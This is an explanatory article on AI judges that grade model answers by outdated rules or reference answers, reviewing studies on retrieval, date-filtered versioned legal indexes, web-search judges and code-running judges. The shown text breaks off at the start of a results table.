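# AI judges that look up current rules before grading

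## Why an AI judge goes out of date when the rules change

An AI judge is a large language model that grades another model's answers. Developers use judges because people are too slow and too expensive to read free-text answers by the thousand. Given a question, the judge scores an answer, gives a verdict such as "correct", or picks the better of two answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing between two answers as the dominant format.

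An AI judge often gets a rubric, which lists the criteria a good answer has to meet, or a reference answer, which is supplied as correct for comparison. When neither covers a point, the judge relies on model memory, meaning what it learned in training and can state without looking anything up. Model memory includes nothing published after the training cutoff, the date when the training data ends.

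In evaluation, developers combine the judge's grades into a score and use it to compare models. In training, they use the grades as the reward for reinforcement learning, which makes the graded model more likely to give the kinds of answers that earned high grades. A wrong grade therefore makes an evaluation score misleading, and in training it teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

In law, tax, medicine, technical standards and software, the rules that determine the right answer keep changing. A judge is stale when it grades by a rule that has been replaced. The proposed remedy is grounding, or giving the judge outside documents or tool results to grade by. This usually involves retrieval, a search step that picks relevant passages from a document collection or the web. How much retrieval helps depends on where the old rule is stored and which date's rules apply to the question. A small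 German tenancy dispute shows why both matter.

### A tenant objects by email

Section 574b of the German Civil Code sets out how a tenant may object, on grounds of hardship, to the termination of a lease. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) built a test question around it in *Asking For An Old Friend*. On 10 February 2025, a tenant receives an ordinary notice of termination. She cannot find another flat, and on 20 February she emails the landlord an objection explaining her hardship. The landlord rejects it as formally invalid because it is not a hand-signed letter. The test question is whether the objection was valid in form.

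Until the end of 2024, Section 574b required "written form", which meant a handwritten signature. It now requires only "text form", a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it, so an email is enough. The Bundestag's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), an act to cut bureaucracy, made the change by replacing the German word for "in writing" with the words for "in text form" in one sentence of the section. The legal publisher Haufe and the tenants' association Deutscher Mieterbund (2025) both date the new rule to 1 January 2025. The act temporarily keeps the old form requirements for some existing leases, but only for commercial premises and farmland.

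Now suppose the judge has only the old rule. It fails a model that answers that the email was enough, and passes one that answers that the objection is void because it wasn't signed. Both grades are wrong, but neither looks odd, because the judge's explanation would cite the correct section and give a reason that was good law until seven weeks before the email.

A judge that always applies the newest text can misgrade questions about earlier events. If the events in the example had happened three months earlier, the notice would have arrived on 10 November 2024 and the email would have gone out on 20 November. The written-form requirement still applied then, and a simple email did not satisfy it, so the landlord would have been right. A judge using today's Civil Code would pass the answer "valid" and fail the answer "invalid", again getting both grades backwards.

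The judge needs the version in force, the text that was legally valid on the relevant date. In this dispute, that is the day the tenant declares her objection, not the date of the lease or the grading. So a tenant who received notice in December 2024 and emailed her objection in January 2025 would fall under the new rule, although the dispute began under the old one.

Questions about old facts are common, since tax audits and court cases routinely concern earlier years. Prior and colleagues give another example from criminal procedure. On 3 March 2017, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver who smells of alcohol, although a magistrate is on duty and could authorise it. The order is unlawful. An amendment that took effect on 24 August 2017 lets the police order such samples themselves, so an AI judge that applies the current text would wrongly call the order lawful. Prior and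 colleagues call this preference for a newer provision where an older one governs "recency bias". They call the opposite error, using a superseded rule after an amendment, "post-cutoff staleness". Models that answer legal questions from memory are prone to both.

### Where the old rule can sit

The first likely cause is the model's memory. If nearly everything a judge learned about Section 574b dates from before 2025, it will tend to treat a signature as required. Retrieval addresses this problem most directly because it gives the judge the current wording when it grades. The judge may still follow its memory instead of that wording.

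The rubric can also contain the old rule. For example, a criterion written in 2023 might read "states that the objection requires a handwritten signature" and never have been revised. A judge that knows the current rule will still deduct the point from a correct answer if it is instructed to apply the rubric as written. Retrieval can help only if the judge is allowed to check the rubric against the source and overrule the rubric.

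A reference answer raises the same problem, but it is harder to spot because the answer may state only the conclusion, "the objection is invalid", with no rule or date. To detect that the answer is out of date, the judge has to answer the question itself from the retrieved text and then favor its own result over an answer labeled correct.

The document collection that retrieval searches can also be out of date. If it holds a copy of the Civil Code downloaded in 2024, retrieval will return the old handwritten-signature rule, now backed by the authority of a source. A judge that had the new rule in memory might even get worse. Searching the same collection more won't help until whoever maintains it updates it. Open web search avoids relying on this outdated copy, but the web holds the current text alongside years of pages explaining the old one.

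The old rule may well appear in several of these places at once. If the rubric, the reference answer and the judge's memory all date from 2023, they will agree, but their agreement is not evidence that the rule still holds.

### How fast reference answers age

The best measurements of how reference answers go out of date come from general knowledge rather than law. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five widely used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with stored answers. One of them, SelfAware, still gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong.

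The study first used a language model to pick out time-sensitive questions, which have a checkable answer that can change. It then searched the web on 18 and 19 July 2025 for the current answers and counted how often the stored answers differed. Across the benchmarks, 24% to 64% of the time-sensitive questions had a stored answer that differed, but these questions are a small part of every benchmark. A peer reviewer of the paper by Jiang and colleagues multiplied that percentage by the time-sensitive share of each benchmark, which gives the last column below.

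| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated, of the time-sensitive | Outdated, of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The reviewer thought the paper should have been open about how small the last column is. Jiang and colleagues replied that the harm should be measured among time-sensitive questions, because it arises only there. They used an "evaluation misleading rate", which is the share of time-sensitive questions on which a model gives the current answer but is marked wrong because the stored answer is old. Across eight models from 2023 and 2024, the rate ranged from about 8% to 24%.

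Both sides have a point, because the figure that matters depends on the test. GPT-4o-mini lost 17% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions this way, which is a little over two points of its total BoolQ score. On TriviaQA, the equivalent loss is less than half a point. Losses of that size are tolerable on a general quiz, but almost every question in a test on tax thresholds or statutory deadlines is time-sensitive, so the larger percentages are the relevant ones there. However, the study covered populations and office-holders and did not measure how fast rules change, so I would not apply its percentages to statutes.

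Looked-up answers can also be wrong. The "current" answers in the study came from a search pipeline, and annotators who checked 105 of them judged 89.5% accurate. An error rate of about one in ten could account for a fair part of the lowest drift figure, the 24% for Natural Questions.

The same study also measured the effect of old documents. Each BoolQ question comes with a supporting passage, and some of the passages are old. Jiang and colleagues ran the time-sensitive questions with and without the passage, and subtracted the share of answers that matched the stored answer from the share that matched current facts. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was +2.7 points without the passage and −12.2 points with it, so the passage shifted the model towards the old answer. Some of this shift is expected, because BoolQ tests reading comprehension and its stored answers are based on those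 passages. But a grounded judge also relies on the documents it is given, so an old passage would shift its answers the same way.

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) separates the effects of outdated training knowledge and outdated documents in work on medical guidelines. Models answer first with no guideline, then with only the earlier recommendation, and then with the earlier recommendation plus evidence from the updated guideline. The second condition matches that of an AI judge whose document collection hasn't been updated.

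### Old verdicts in model memory

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) looked only at what models remember. They built MedRevQA, a set of 16,501 questions, from the abstracts of systematic reviews published by the Cochrane Collaboration between 2000 and January 2024. A systematic review pools the evidence on one medical question. Each question in the set has one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the 512 whose verdict had changed form a second set, MedChangeQA. One of these questions is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2011 review found too little evidence to tell. By 2019 the verdict was a cautious yes, though the benefit may be small.

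Vladika and colleagues had eight models answer the questions without any documents, then scored the answers against both the outdated verdicts and the latest ones. They used F1, which combines the share of a model's verdicts that are right with the share of the right verdicts it finds, on a scale from 0 to 100. Six of the eight models scored higher against the outdated verdicts. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 34.1 against the outdated verdicts and 31.1 against the latest. Llama 3.3 did clearly better against the latest verdicts, scoring 34.1 compared with 26.7 against the outdated ones. Depending on the model, between 32% and 41% of answers matched the outdated verdict.

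These numbers are good enough evidence that the models had not learned the latest verdict, but much weaker evidence that they were strongly biased toward the old one. With three possible verdicts, blind guessing would pick the outdated one about a third of the time, and F1 scores in the low thirties are also close to guessing.

Other findings in the paper are better evidence. On the full set of questions, average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any year before. One model, OLMo 2, has a public training corpus, so Vladika and colleagues could count how often each review's title appears in it. Older reviews tended to appear more often, because old findings have had more time to spread across the web. Most of the latest verdicts were published before 2023, the year the paper gives for the models' training cutoffs, so the cutoff does not explain the pattern. The models could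 have learned the newer verdicts, but the older ones appeared more often in the training data.

A recent training cutoff therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI judge will apply the current rule. The training data of a 2026 model probably still contains many more pages where Section 574b requires a signed letter than pages where it allows an email.

Even crude retrieval helped. Vladika and colleagues gave five of the models the abstract of the top search result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, along with each question. The models' F1 scores against the latest verdicts rose by between 3 and 16 points. The best score was still only 42, and the top search result may not be the latest review.

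### Wrong labels that are not old labels

When a reference answer is wrong in a field with changing rules, the cause needs checking, because it may not be a rule change. In the clinical benchmark MedCalc-Bench, for example, models read a patient's notes and compute a medical score, such as a risk of stroke or a measure of kidney function. Scripts computed the benchmark's stored answers, or labels, from patient data that GPT-4 had extracted. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels are likely wrong or impossible to compute.

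That figure comes from five AI agents, all copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search and a code tool. They recomputed every score without seeing the stored label, and a new label usually counted only if four of the five agreed. This produced 887 new labels. In 220 cases the new label differed from the stored one by more than 5%, and in 66 more the agents found that the notes did not allow an answer. Physicians then worked out their own results for 50 of the most disputed cases. Their results matched the new label 37 times and the stored label 10 times. This is good support for the new labels in those cases, although the new label differed from the physician's result in the other 13.

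Most of the errors are unrelated to changed rules. GPT-4 apparently read a haemoglobin value as albumin. A script counted one component of a coma scale twice. One question asked for a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026), a separate audit of the benchmark's code, found more than 20 errors. One was a misspelt variable name that gave every patient with liver disease zero points for that condition.

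A few of the errors in that audit seem to come from outdated rules. The code used an older formula for the severity of liver disease instead of the newer MELD 3.0, and an opioid conversion factor of 0.13 where US guidance from 2022 gives 2.4. Kidney function is a case between an error and a rule change, because formulas from 2009 and 2021 are both in circulation, and a model may use one while the label is based on the other. When Krohn-Grimberghe put the calculator's specification into the prompt, GLM-4.6V's accuracy rose from 52% to 82%. The specification came from the benchmark's own code, so part of the gain may have come from the model and label using the same version.

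Bad labels do the same damage whatever their cause. Ye and colleagues report that grading leading models against the original labels understates their accuracy by 16 to 23 points. They also used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B. One was rewarded for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recomputed ones. Both began at 28% on the physicians' 50 cases. Late in training, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38%, and the copy trained on the recomputed labels averaged 52%. The rewards came from comparing answers directly with the labels, without a judge model, but a judge that used the same labels as reference answers would give much the same rewards.

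### When the answers change and the rules do not

Judges also go out of date for a reason unrelated to the rules. Many are fine-tuned, which means a general model was trained further on examples of grading. Those examples contain answers from the models available at the time, and newer models write different answers.

Singh and colleagues isolated this effect with mathematics problems, whose correct answers don't change. They sorted models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. The judge had to pick the right answer from a pair written by the same model, one right and one wrong. The researchers trained judges from three base models with three training methods. In all nine combinations, judges trained on the older models' answers were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the newer models' answers.

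When Singh and colleagues tested judges on newer models' answers, those trained on newer answers outperformed their counterparts trained on older answers in every combination, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Both groups graded the same answers, so the difference must come from the training examples, not from newer models' mistakes being harder to catch. The mismatch did less harm in the other direction. Judges trained on newer answers graded the older ones between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on those older answers.

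Looking up the law does not help a judge recognize the new kinds of mistakes that newer models make, because no document describes them. A judge that has the right version of Section 574b can still accept a long, well-argued wrong answer of a kind absent from its training. Retraining the judge on newer answers addresses that weakness, but it will not teach the judge the text-form rule unless the new examples happen to contain it.

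## How a judge looks up sources before grading

A judge that grades by the current rule has to identify what needs checking, find a text that settles it, and compare the answer with that text. For example, the graded model might answer that the objection the tenant emailed on 20 February 2025 is void because Section 574b requires a signed letter.

The judge first reads the question and the answer and extracts the claims that decide the grade. Here, those claims are that the section requires a signature and that the objection is therefore void. It also extracts the relevant date, here the day of the email. A judge that skips this step will search for Section 574b in general and grade by whichever version comes up.

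Next, the judge writes search queries, and their wording affects the results. "574b objection handwritten signature" tends to return pages that explain the old rule, while "574b form of objection February 2025" doesn't assume an answer. The search returns documents such as the statute, a publisher's commentary and an advice page for tenants. These are often too long for the prompt, so the judge or a separate ranking program picks out a few passages. The judge then compares each claim with those passages. The first claim contradicts the current wording and the second depends on the first, so the judge fails the answer and cites the passage as its reason.

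In symbols, the process has two stages:

E = R(x, y, t), then g = J(x, y, E)

Here x is the question, y the answer, t the relevant date, R the search and E the evidence it returns. J is the judge, and g is its grade with reasons. A judge that relies on model memory alone computes J(x, y). A judge given E still uses that memory, since the same model usually writes the queries and interprets the results.

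### How good steps make a mediocre judge

The judge has to find the right document, get the version in force, read it correctly and apply it correctly to the answer. The chance that all four steps succeed is a product, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

P(all four) = P(document) × P(version | document) × P(reading | document, version) × P(application | document, version, reading)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a judge finds the right document 95% of the time and picks the right version in 90% of those cases. It then reads that version correctly 92% of the time and applies a correctly read rule properly 90% of the time. Each rate looks respectable on its own, but the judge would complete all four steps only 71% of the time. Perfecting the version step would raise this only to 79%, because the other three steps would still fail as often. If an answer depended on three separate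 rules and the errors were independent, the judge would check all three correctly only about 36% of the time.

The share of correct grades will be higher than 71%, because a judge can make a mistake and still reach the right verdict. If half of the failed attempts produced the right grade by luck, 85% of the grades would be correct. Lucky correct grades are much less likely on questions where an amendment reversed the answer, because a judge using the old text will tend to give the wrong grade. The old text does no harm where the rule never changed, so a judge can score well on a test that mixes amended and unchanged rules and still fail on most of the amended ones.

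To find the weak step, a developer has to measure each step separately. *The RAT* (2026) presents a statistical model for evaluating systems that retrieve documents and then answer, and it separates retrieval success from task success. It also tests GPT-4o-mini as a judge of both. Compared with human labels, the judge recognized most successes but passed a substantial share of failures, so it overestimated the success rates. A developer who used a judge's own estimates in the product formula could easily get too high a result.

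### Six ways to supply the rule

Designs differ in who finds the rule and how often they have to find it.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text in the prompt | Question, answer and a text chosen in advance | Grade with reasons | One model call per answer, plus the work of choosing and updating the text |
| Retrieval from a curated collection | Question, answer and passages from a maintained set of documents | Grade with the passages behind it | A search and one or more model calls per answer, plus upkeep of the collection |
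| Repeated web search | Question, answer and results from several rounds of searching | Grade with reasons and a record of the search | Several searches and model calls per answer |
| Rubric written from retrieved guidelines | First the question and guidelines, then the rubric and each answer | A rubric, then a score for each answer | A search per question and a model call per answer |
| Database lookup | A key such as a tax year, and the value in the answer | Match or mismatch | Almost nothing per answer, but people have to build and update the database |
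| Running code | The answer's code, some tests and an installed version of a library | Test results or error messages, then a grade | Computing time and a secure place to run unknown code |

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) used the first design on essays from the Thai bar exam. Each judge received the question, the official answer, the essay and the full text of the Thai Bar Council's grading regulation. It had no search or other tools, and it returned one of eight tiers, a score and a paragraph citing the decisive sections of the Civil and Commercial Code. The regulation sets out how examiners award marks, but the listed inputs do not include the Code. The judge had to take the law from the official answer or from memory, so it could easily have missed an amendment made after examiners wrote that answer.

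Even when the prompt contains the right text, the judge might not use it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) states that it is unclear how much judges rely on information in the prompt.

A curated collection can lag behind the law, and the web mixes old pages with new ones, but a collection's maintainers can at least record when each text was valid.

Writing a rubric from retrieved guidelines saves money when many answers to the same question need grading, as in reinforcement learning, because the search happens only once. But the saved rubric goes out of date like any other unless the developer repeats the search.

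A database suits rules that reduce to a single value. For example, a table could list each value of the opioid conversion factor that Krohn-Grimberghe found to be outdated in MedCalc-Bench, along with its start date, and a program could compare numbers without interpreting prose. But a judge can't use a table of values to decide whether an email names its sender clearly enough to count as text form.

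### SAGE, a judge that searches in rounds

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a judge that searches the web repeatedly. The system, whose name stands for Search-AuGmented Evaluation, decides whether a short answer is true without seeing a reference answer. One language model plays every role. In each round it writes a query and receives up to three search results, each with a title, a short extract and an address. It summarizes them, then writes a reflection on whether the summary supports the answer, contradicts it or leaves it open. The query, summary and reflection go into a running record, M, which guides the next query. After three rounds the model reads the record and returns a true-or-false verdict v and a rationale ρ:

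(v, ρ) = J(x, y, M)

In one case, a model was asked when someone last threw a perfect game in baseball, and it answered 15 August 2012. SAGE first searched for "last perfect game in MLB history" and found one from 28 June 2023. In its reflection, SAGE judged the answer outdated. It then searched for perfect games after 2012 and graded the answer false.

SAGE writes the first query from the question alone, so a wrong answer cannot influence it, but the model's memory still can. A sample query in the prompt, for a question about the year of the Apollo 11 moon landing, already contains "1969". A query written the same way for Section 574b would include "handwritten signature".

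#### Agreement with human graders

Badshah and colleagues drew 300 questions from each of five datasets and used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro both to answer them and to judge the answers. Three graduate researchers marked 1,800 of the answers, taken from AmbigQA, which has ambiguous questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources. They measured agreement between graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree.

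Kappa was higher with SAGE than without search in all 18 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.58 without search and from 0.41 to 0.91 with SAGE. GPT-4 scored between 0.70 and 0.90 when it graded with the reference answer. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, SAGE scored higher than that reference-based grader on AmbigQA but lower on HotpotQA.

These results are good evidence that searching improves a judge, but they don't isolate the effect of outdated reference answers. The researchers could look facts up, but their instructions made the stored reference answer the main standard. If a stored answer was out of date, a correct verdict from SAGE could have counted as a mistake.

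FreshQA, a dataset about recent events, is closer to the problem. Badshah and colleagues had no human labels for it, so they measured how often SAGE agreed with GPT-4, which graded using the reference answers. Averaged over the nine pairings of judge and answering model, SAGE raised agreement by about 16 percentage points on FreshQA. On TriviaQA, which covers general trivia, the average gain was about one point, and agreement fell slightly in two pairings. This pattern is what we would expect if searching helps mainly by supplying information the judge lacks. The FreshQA gain may be understated because the reference answers date from December 2024 and at least some of the searches took place in 2025.

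#### What the search adds

Badshah and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table shows agreement with the human graders, measured by kappa, for answers written by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, except in the row with three models.

| Setting | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict, no search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Majority of ten verdicts, no search | 0.52 | 0.49 |
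| Majority of three different models, no search | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One search, no summary or reflection | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| One round with summary and reflection | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Adding one search improved grading more than any other single change. However, a vote among three models produced much of the same gain without consulting any documents, so part of the improvement probably comes from catching careless verdicts. Voting would not help with Section 574b if all three models applied the old rule.

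More searching helped at first, but a fourth round lowered performance because redundant and irrelevant results filled the prompt. On AmbigQA, replacing the search engine Serper with Tavily cut kappa from 0.91 to 0.70. Searching with the original question instead of queries written by the model reduced macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false verdicts, from 0.96 to 0.84.

Three rounds take ten model calls and about 26 seconds per answer, compared with one call and under two seconds for a judge that doesn't search. At April 2026 prices, SAGE with GPT-4o-mini cost about 0.43 cents per answer. At that rate, a test of 300 questions would cost about $1.30, but grading a million answers in training would cost about $4,300, even with this small model.

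#### Where SAGE went wrong

Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with the human majority. In 32, the largest group, the judge misread accurate evidence or reasoned badly from it. These errors belong to the last two terms of the product formula. In 23 cases the judge misunderstood the question, and in 15 it found too little evidence. In 13 it relied on memory and made up support for its verdict, and in 7 it failed to resolve a conflict between sources. The published categories add up to only 90 cases.

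One of the misunderstandings closely resembles a mistake about the relevant date. The question was when the Royal Liverpool Hospital opened, before its redevelopment. SAGE found that the original hospital opened in 1978 and moved to its new building in 2022. In its reflection, SAGE recognized that the question was about the earlier event, but it still accepted 2022 in its final verdict.

Two features of SAGE's design would matter more for changing rules than they did in these tests. The final prompt lets the judge rely on its own knowledge when the evidence is inconclusive, so if a search misses an amendment, the judge can end up applying the outdated rule. SAGE also does not measure how reliable a source is, so if several pages repeat the old signature rule, it cannot discount them.

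### Grading with the right text already supplied

ContextualJudgeBench tests grading without search. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, assembled 2,000 pairs of responses, each with the source text needed to compare them. The judge must apply four criteria in order: whether a response rightly answers or declines to answer, which response is more faithful to the source, which is more complete, and which is more concise. Each judge sees every pair twice, once in each order, and scores only if it picks the better response both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

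The best of 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. That sounds alarming for a grounded judge, but the average combines very different tasks.

| Task | o1's score |
|---|---|
| Preferring an answer to a refusal when the source has the answer | 96.0% |
| Preferring a refusal when the source lacks the answer | 48.4% |
| Faithfulness, question answering | 84.4% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2% |
| Completeness, question answering | 48.4% |
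| Completeness, summaries | 63.7% |
| Conciseness, question answering | 15.3% |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0% |

The conciseness scores are at or below the level of guessing, probably because judges tend to prefer longer responses, and they pull the average down. Without them, o1 would average about 67%. The second row is more worrying if the judge will grade legal or medical answers. When the retrieved passage doesn't settle the question, a judge should favor the response that states this, and o1 did so less than half the time.

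Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o check whether the reasons six other models gave for their correct choices were based on the right criterion. Counting only the correct choices that passed this check lowered the scores by about 20 percentage points on average. The reasons were generally sound for refusals and faithfulness but not for completeness and conciseness. Taking a majority vote among several judges, or among repeated verdicts from one judge, rarely helped. Longer sources and longer responses made grading less accurate, which is a reason to give the judge the relevant subsection of a statute rather than the whole chapter.

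Training on examples that include the source helps considerably. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 4,000 pairs of answers with their source documents. Reward models give each response a number instead of a written verdict. The best one scored about 75% on ContextualJudgeBench. Guessing scores 50% for models of this type, so it is fairer to compare that result with the best earlier reward model they tested, which scored about 60%, than with o1. The same model reached only 57% when the documents were removed from its training data, so practice at choosing between answers was evidently not enough to teach it to check them against a source.

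Newer general models do well on a simpler task. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, altered one fact in a set of passages, for example changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. They had models answer questions from the altered passages, then asked GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to check the answers against the originals. This resembles a judge that has the correct version of a rule grading a model that has read an old one.

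The judges flagged the false fact in 84.6% of 1,212 verdicts on answers that stated it outright, but only two-thirds of the time when an answer gave both the true and the false fact. False alarms seem to have been rare. The judges never flagged the 14 answers that had kept the original fact, and human reviewers checked 25 suspected false alarms and confirmed none. These figures suggest that the last two terms of the product formula multiply to about 0.85 for answers that plainly contradict a short passage, so a judge with perfect retrieval would still miss about one such error in seven.

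### Running the answer's code

When grading code, a judge can sometimes run the answer instead of looking up the rule. If the answer calls a function that the library has since removed, running it with the current version will produce an error, even if the judge would have accepted the call from memory.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that chooses among several tools when comparing two responses. A language model first answers questions about each response, such as whether running code would help. The system then runs the tools that seem useful. One tool splits the response into separate facts and checks each by web search, another executes code, and a third uses code to check mathematics. A final model call uses the results to pick the better response. If no tool seems useful, the system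 uses an ordinary judge's verdict.

The largest gains came on difficult programming problems, where one solution was correct and the other was a failed attempt by GPT-4. A strong existing judge picked the correct solution only 38% of the time, worse than guessing, while the version with tools picked it 72% of the time. The judges without tools seemed to favor GPT-4's code, perhaps because of its style, and running the code corrected for that. On simple programming tasks, where judges built on GPT-4-class models were already more than 97% accurate, the tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points.

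The benefit of web search was less clear. On long factual responses, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63% to 81% when the original prompt simply asked for the better text. But a more detailed prompt, which included asking the judge to write its own answer first, reached 78% without any search, and adding the tools to that version gained only two more points. Findeis and colleagues had inserted the factual errors in this test, so a judge could often detect them from memory. A judge would be much less likely to remember a recent amendment, so a detailed prompt would help less there.

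A judge with access to a tool may still use it badly. Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 of the system's wrong choices and found that it had picked the wrong tool in nine. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), from Emory University and Google, let the small model Qwen3-8B write and run Python while judging, in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. Its average accuracy at choosing between two responses barely changed, from 65.5% to 65.7%, and its accuracy at scoring responses one at a time fell from 61.1% to 56.7%. The model improved substantially only after they trained it to use the tool.

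The programming and Python tests mostly involve self-contained problems whose correct solutions don't depend on the version of a library, so they show that running code can expose faults but don't measure how often it exposes outdated code. That depends on which library versions the developer has installed, because a judge running last year's version will pass a call that the current version rejects. Judges of code don't yet make much use of such checks. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, describes the practice of connecting judges to outside software tools as still in its early stages.

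## Finding the version of a rule that applied on the relevant date

A search can find the right article but return a version that didn't apply on the relevant date. Article 219 of the French tax code sets the standard rate of corporate income tax. The rate was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020 and 26.5% in 2021, and it has been 25% since 2022. The article's number stayed the same throughout. If a model answers that the standard rate for 2018 was 33⅓%, a judge that looks up the current Article 219 will find 25% and can cite a real article when it marks the correct answer wrong.

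### Why ordinary retrieval returns the wrong version

Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, call this error temporal misgrounding. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents before answering. The error arises partly because an article number identifies the article but not the version, so a question about Article 219 matches every version equally well.

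Successive versions of a rule are hard to tell apart by their wording, because they are nearly identical and often differ only in a single rate or threshold. Many search tools turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The 2018 and 2022 versions of Article 219 have almost the same embedding. Ordinary search also doesn't filter passages by date, so the "2018" in a question is treated as another word to match.

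Often the old text isn't in the collection. Cymbler and colleagues believe that most legal AI products search only current law, in which case no wording of the query can retrieve the 33⅓% rate. But a collection with every version may include texts that parliament has passed but that don't apply yet. The French collection they built contains versions that take effect as late as 2031, and a judge could wrongly apply one of them to a question about today.

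### Selecting the version by date

The remedy is to make the date a condition of the search:

1. Extract the relevant date from the question.
2. Keep only the versions that were valid on that date.
3. Search those versions for the passages that settle the question.
4. Check provenance, meaning that the text handed to the judge really is the version valid on that date.

In symbols, the second step is:

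V(t) = { v : start(v) ≤ t ≤ end(v) }

Here t is the relevant date, start(v) and end(v) are the first and last days on which version v applied, and V(t) is the set of versions that the search may return. A version still in force has no end date, so the program sets end(v) to infinity. For the tenant's email of 20 February 2025, the filter keeps the text-form version of Section 574b and drops the written-form version. For an email of 20 November 2024, it does the reverse.

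The first step, finding the relevant date, is harder than it looks. The system that Prior and colleagues built uses a regular expression, a pattern that matches strings such as "February 20, 2025". This finds dates but doesn't identify which event the rule depends on. The tenant's question contains two dates, one for the landlord's notice and one for her objection. If the rule depends on the objection, and only the objection came after the amendment, taking the first date would select the wrong version.

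The second and third steps can be done in either order. In the German system, the model names the statute, and a program removes the versions that did not apply on the relevant date. The system then either picks the six passages closest in meaning to the question or has the model choose provisions from the statute's table of contents. The French system first searches for five articles, then fetches the version of each that applied on that date. Either order should give the same text if the search finds the right article.

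A program can do the provenance check without a language model if each version of a rule has its own identifier and dates. This takes a lot of data. The main French tax code alone has 21,040 versions of 3,696 articles, and its article on tax-exempt income has 94 versions. Some dates are placeholders, such as the year 2999, which appear in 20 entries in the official data, so the dates also need checking. France offers a public service that returns an article's full history. Germany has no official machine-readable database of old consolidated statutes, so Prior and colleagues used buzer.de, a private website.

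### The French tax test

Cymbler and colleagues tested the method on 209 questions about 33 articles of the tax code, most of them on obscure allowances, thresholds and tariffs. Eleven models answered each question under several conditions. An answer counted as correct only if it named the right article and gave the exact figure for the relevant date. They scored the answers with a program because they distrust AI judges on questions about old law.

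The models averaged 3.0% from memory and 2.7% with the current text of the right article in the prompt. They averaged 98.3% with a versioned index, which stores every version with its dates. Giving them the right version of the right article raised the average only to 99.1%.

The two low figures don't measure how often memory or current law gives a wrong answer in ordinary tax questions, because Cymbler and colleagues screened the questions so that both approaches would fail. They dropped any question that any of the models tested at that stage had answered correctly from memory in four attempts. They also dropped questions whose answer still appears in the current text, and 208 of the final 209 passed that check.

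The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that models copy the right figure almost every time once they have the right version. But conditions were favorable. About 84% of the questions named the article, every question had a clear date, and the researchers made sure the extract in the prompt included the answer. The tenant's question doesn't mention Section 574b, so a judge would have to work out which provision applies before the date filter could help.

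Like most research on this problem, the study tests question-answering models rather than judges. Its retrieval results also apply to judges, because a judge that sends the same query to the same collection gets the same text. In the French test, the collection with only current versions supplied the valid version for none of the questions, while the versioned index supplied it for 99%.

The accuracy figures apply less well to judges. A judge only has to compare an answer with a text, which may be easier than answering, but the answer can also mislead it. For instance, if the judge bases its query on an answer that gives the rate as 25%, an unfiltered search may favor versions that mention 25%.

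### The German comparison with web search

Prior and colleagues tested questions that need legal reasoning as well as a figure. They gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview old and new texts of German statutes and had it write 697 questions with answers. Legal experts kept 312 and rejected some of the others because both versions led to the same result. Of those kept, 115 depend on an amendment made after the models' training cutoff, as the tenant's question does. Another 113 depend on an older version of one provision, and 84 require several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

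The table shows how often answers got full marks for their legal conclusion. An AI judge gave the marks, and a legal expert checked a sample. The last two columns cover the two date-filtered methods described above.

| Question depends on | Model | Memory | Web search | Date filter, table of contents | Date filter, similarity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
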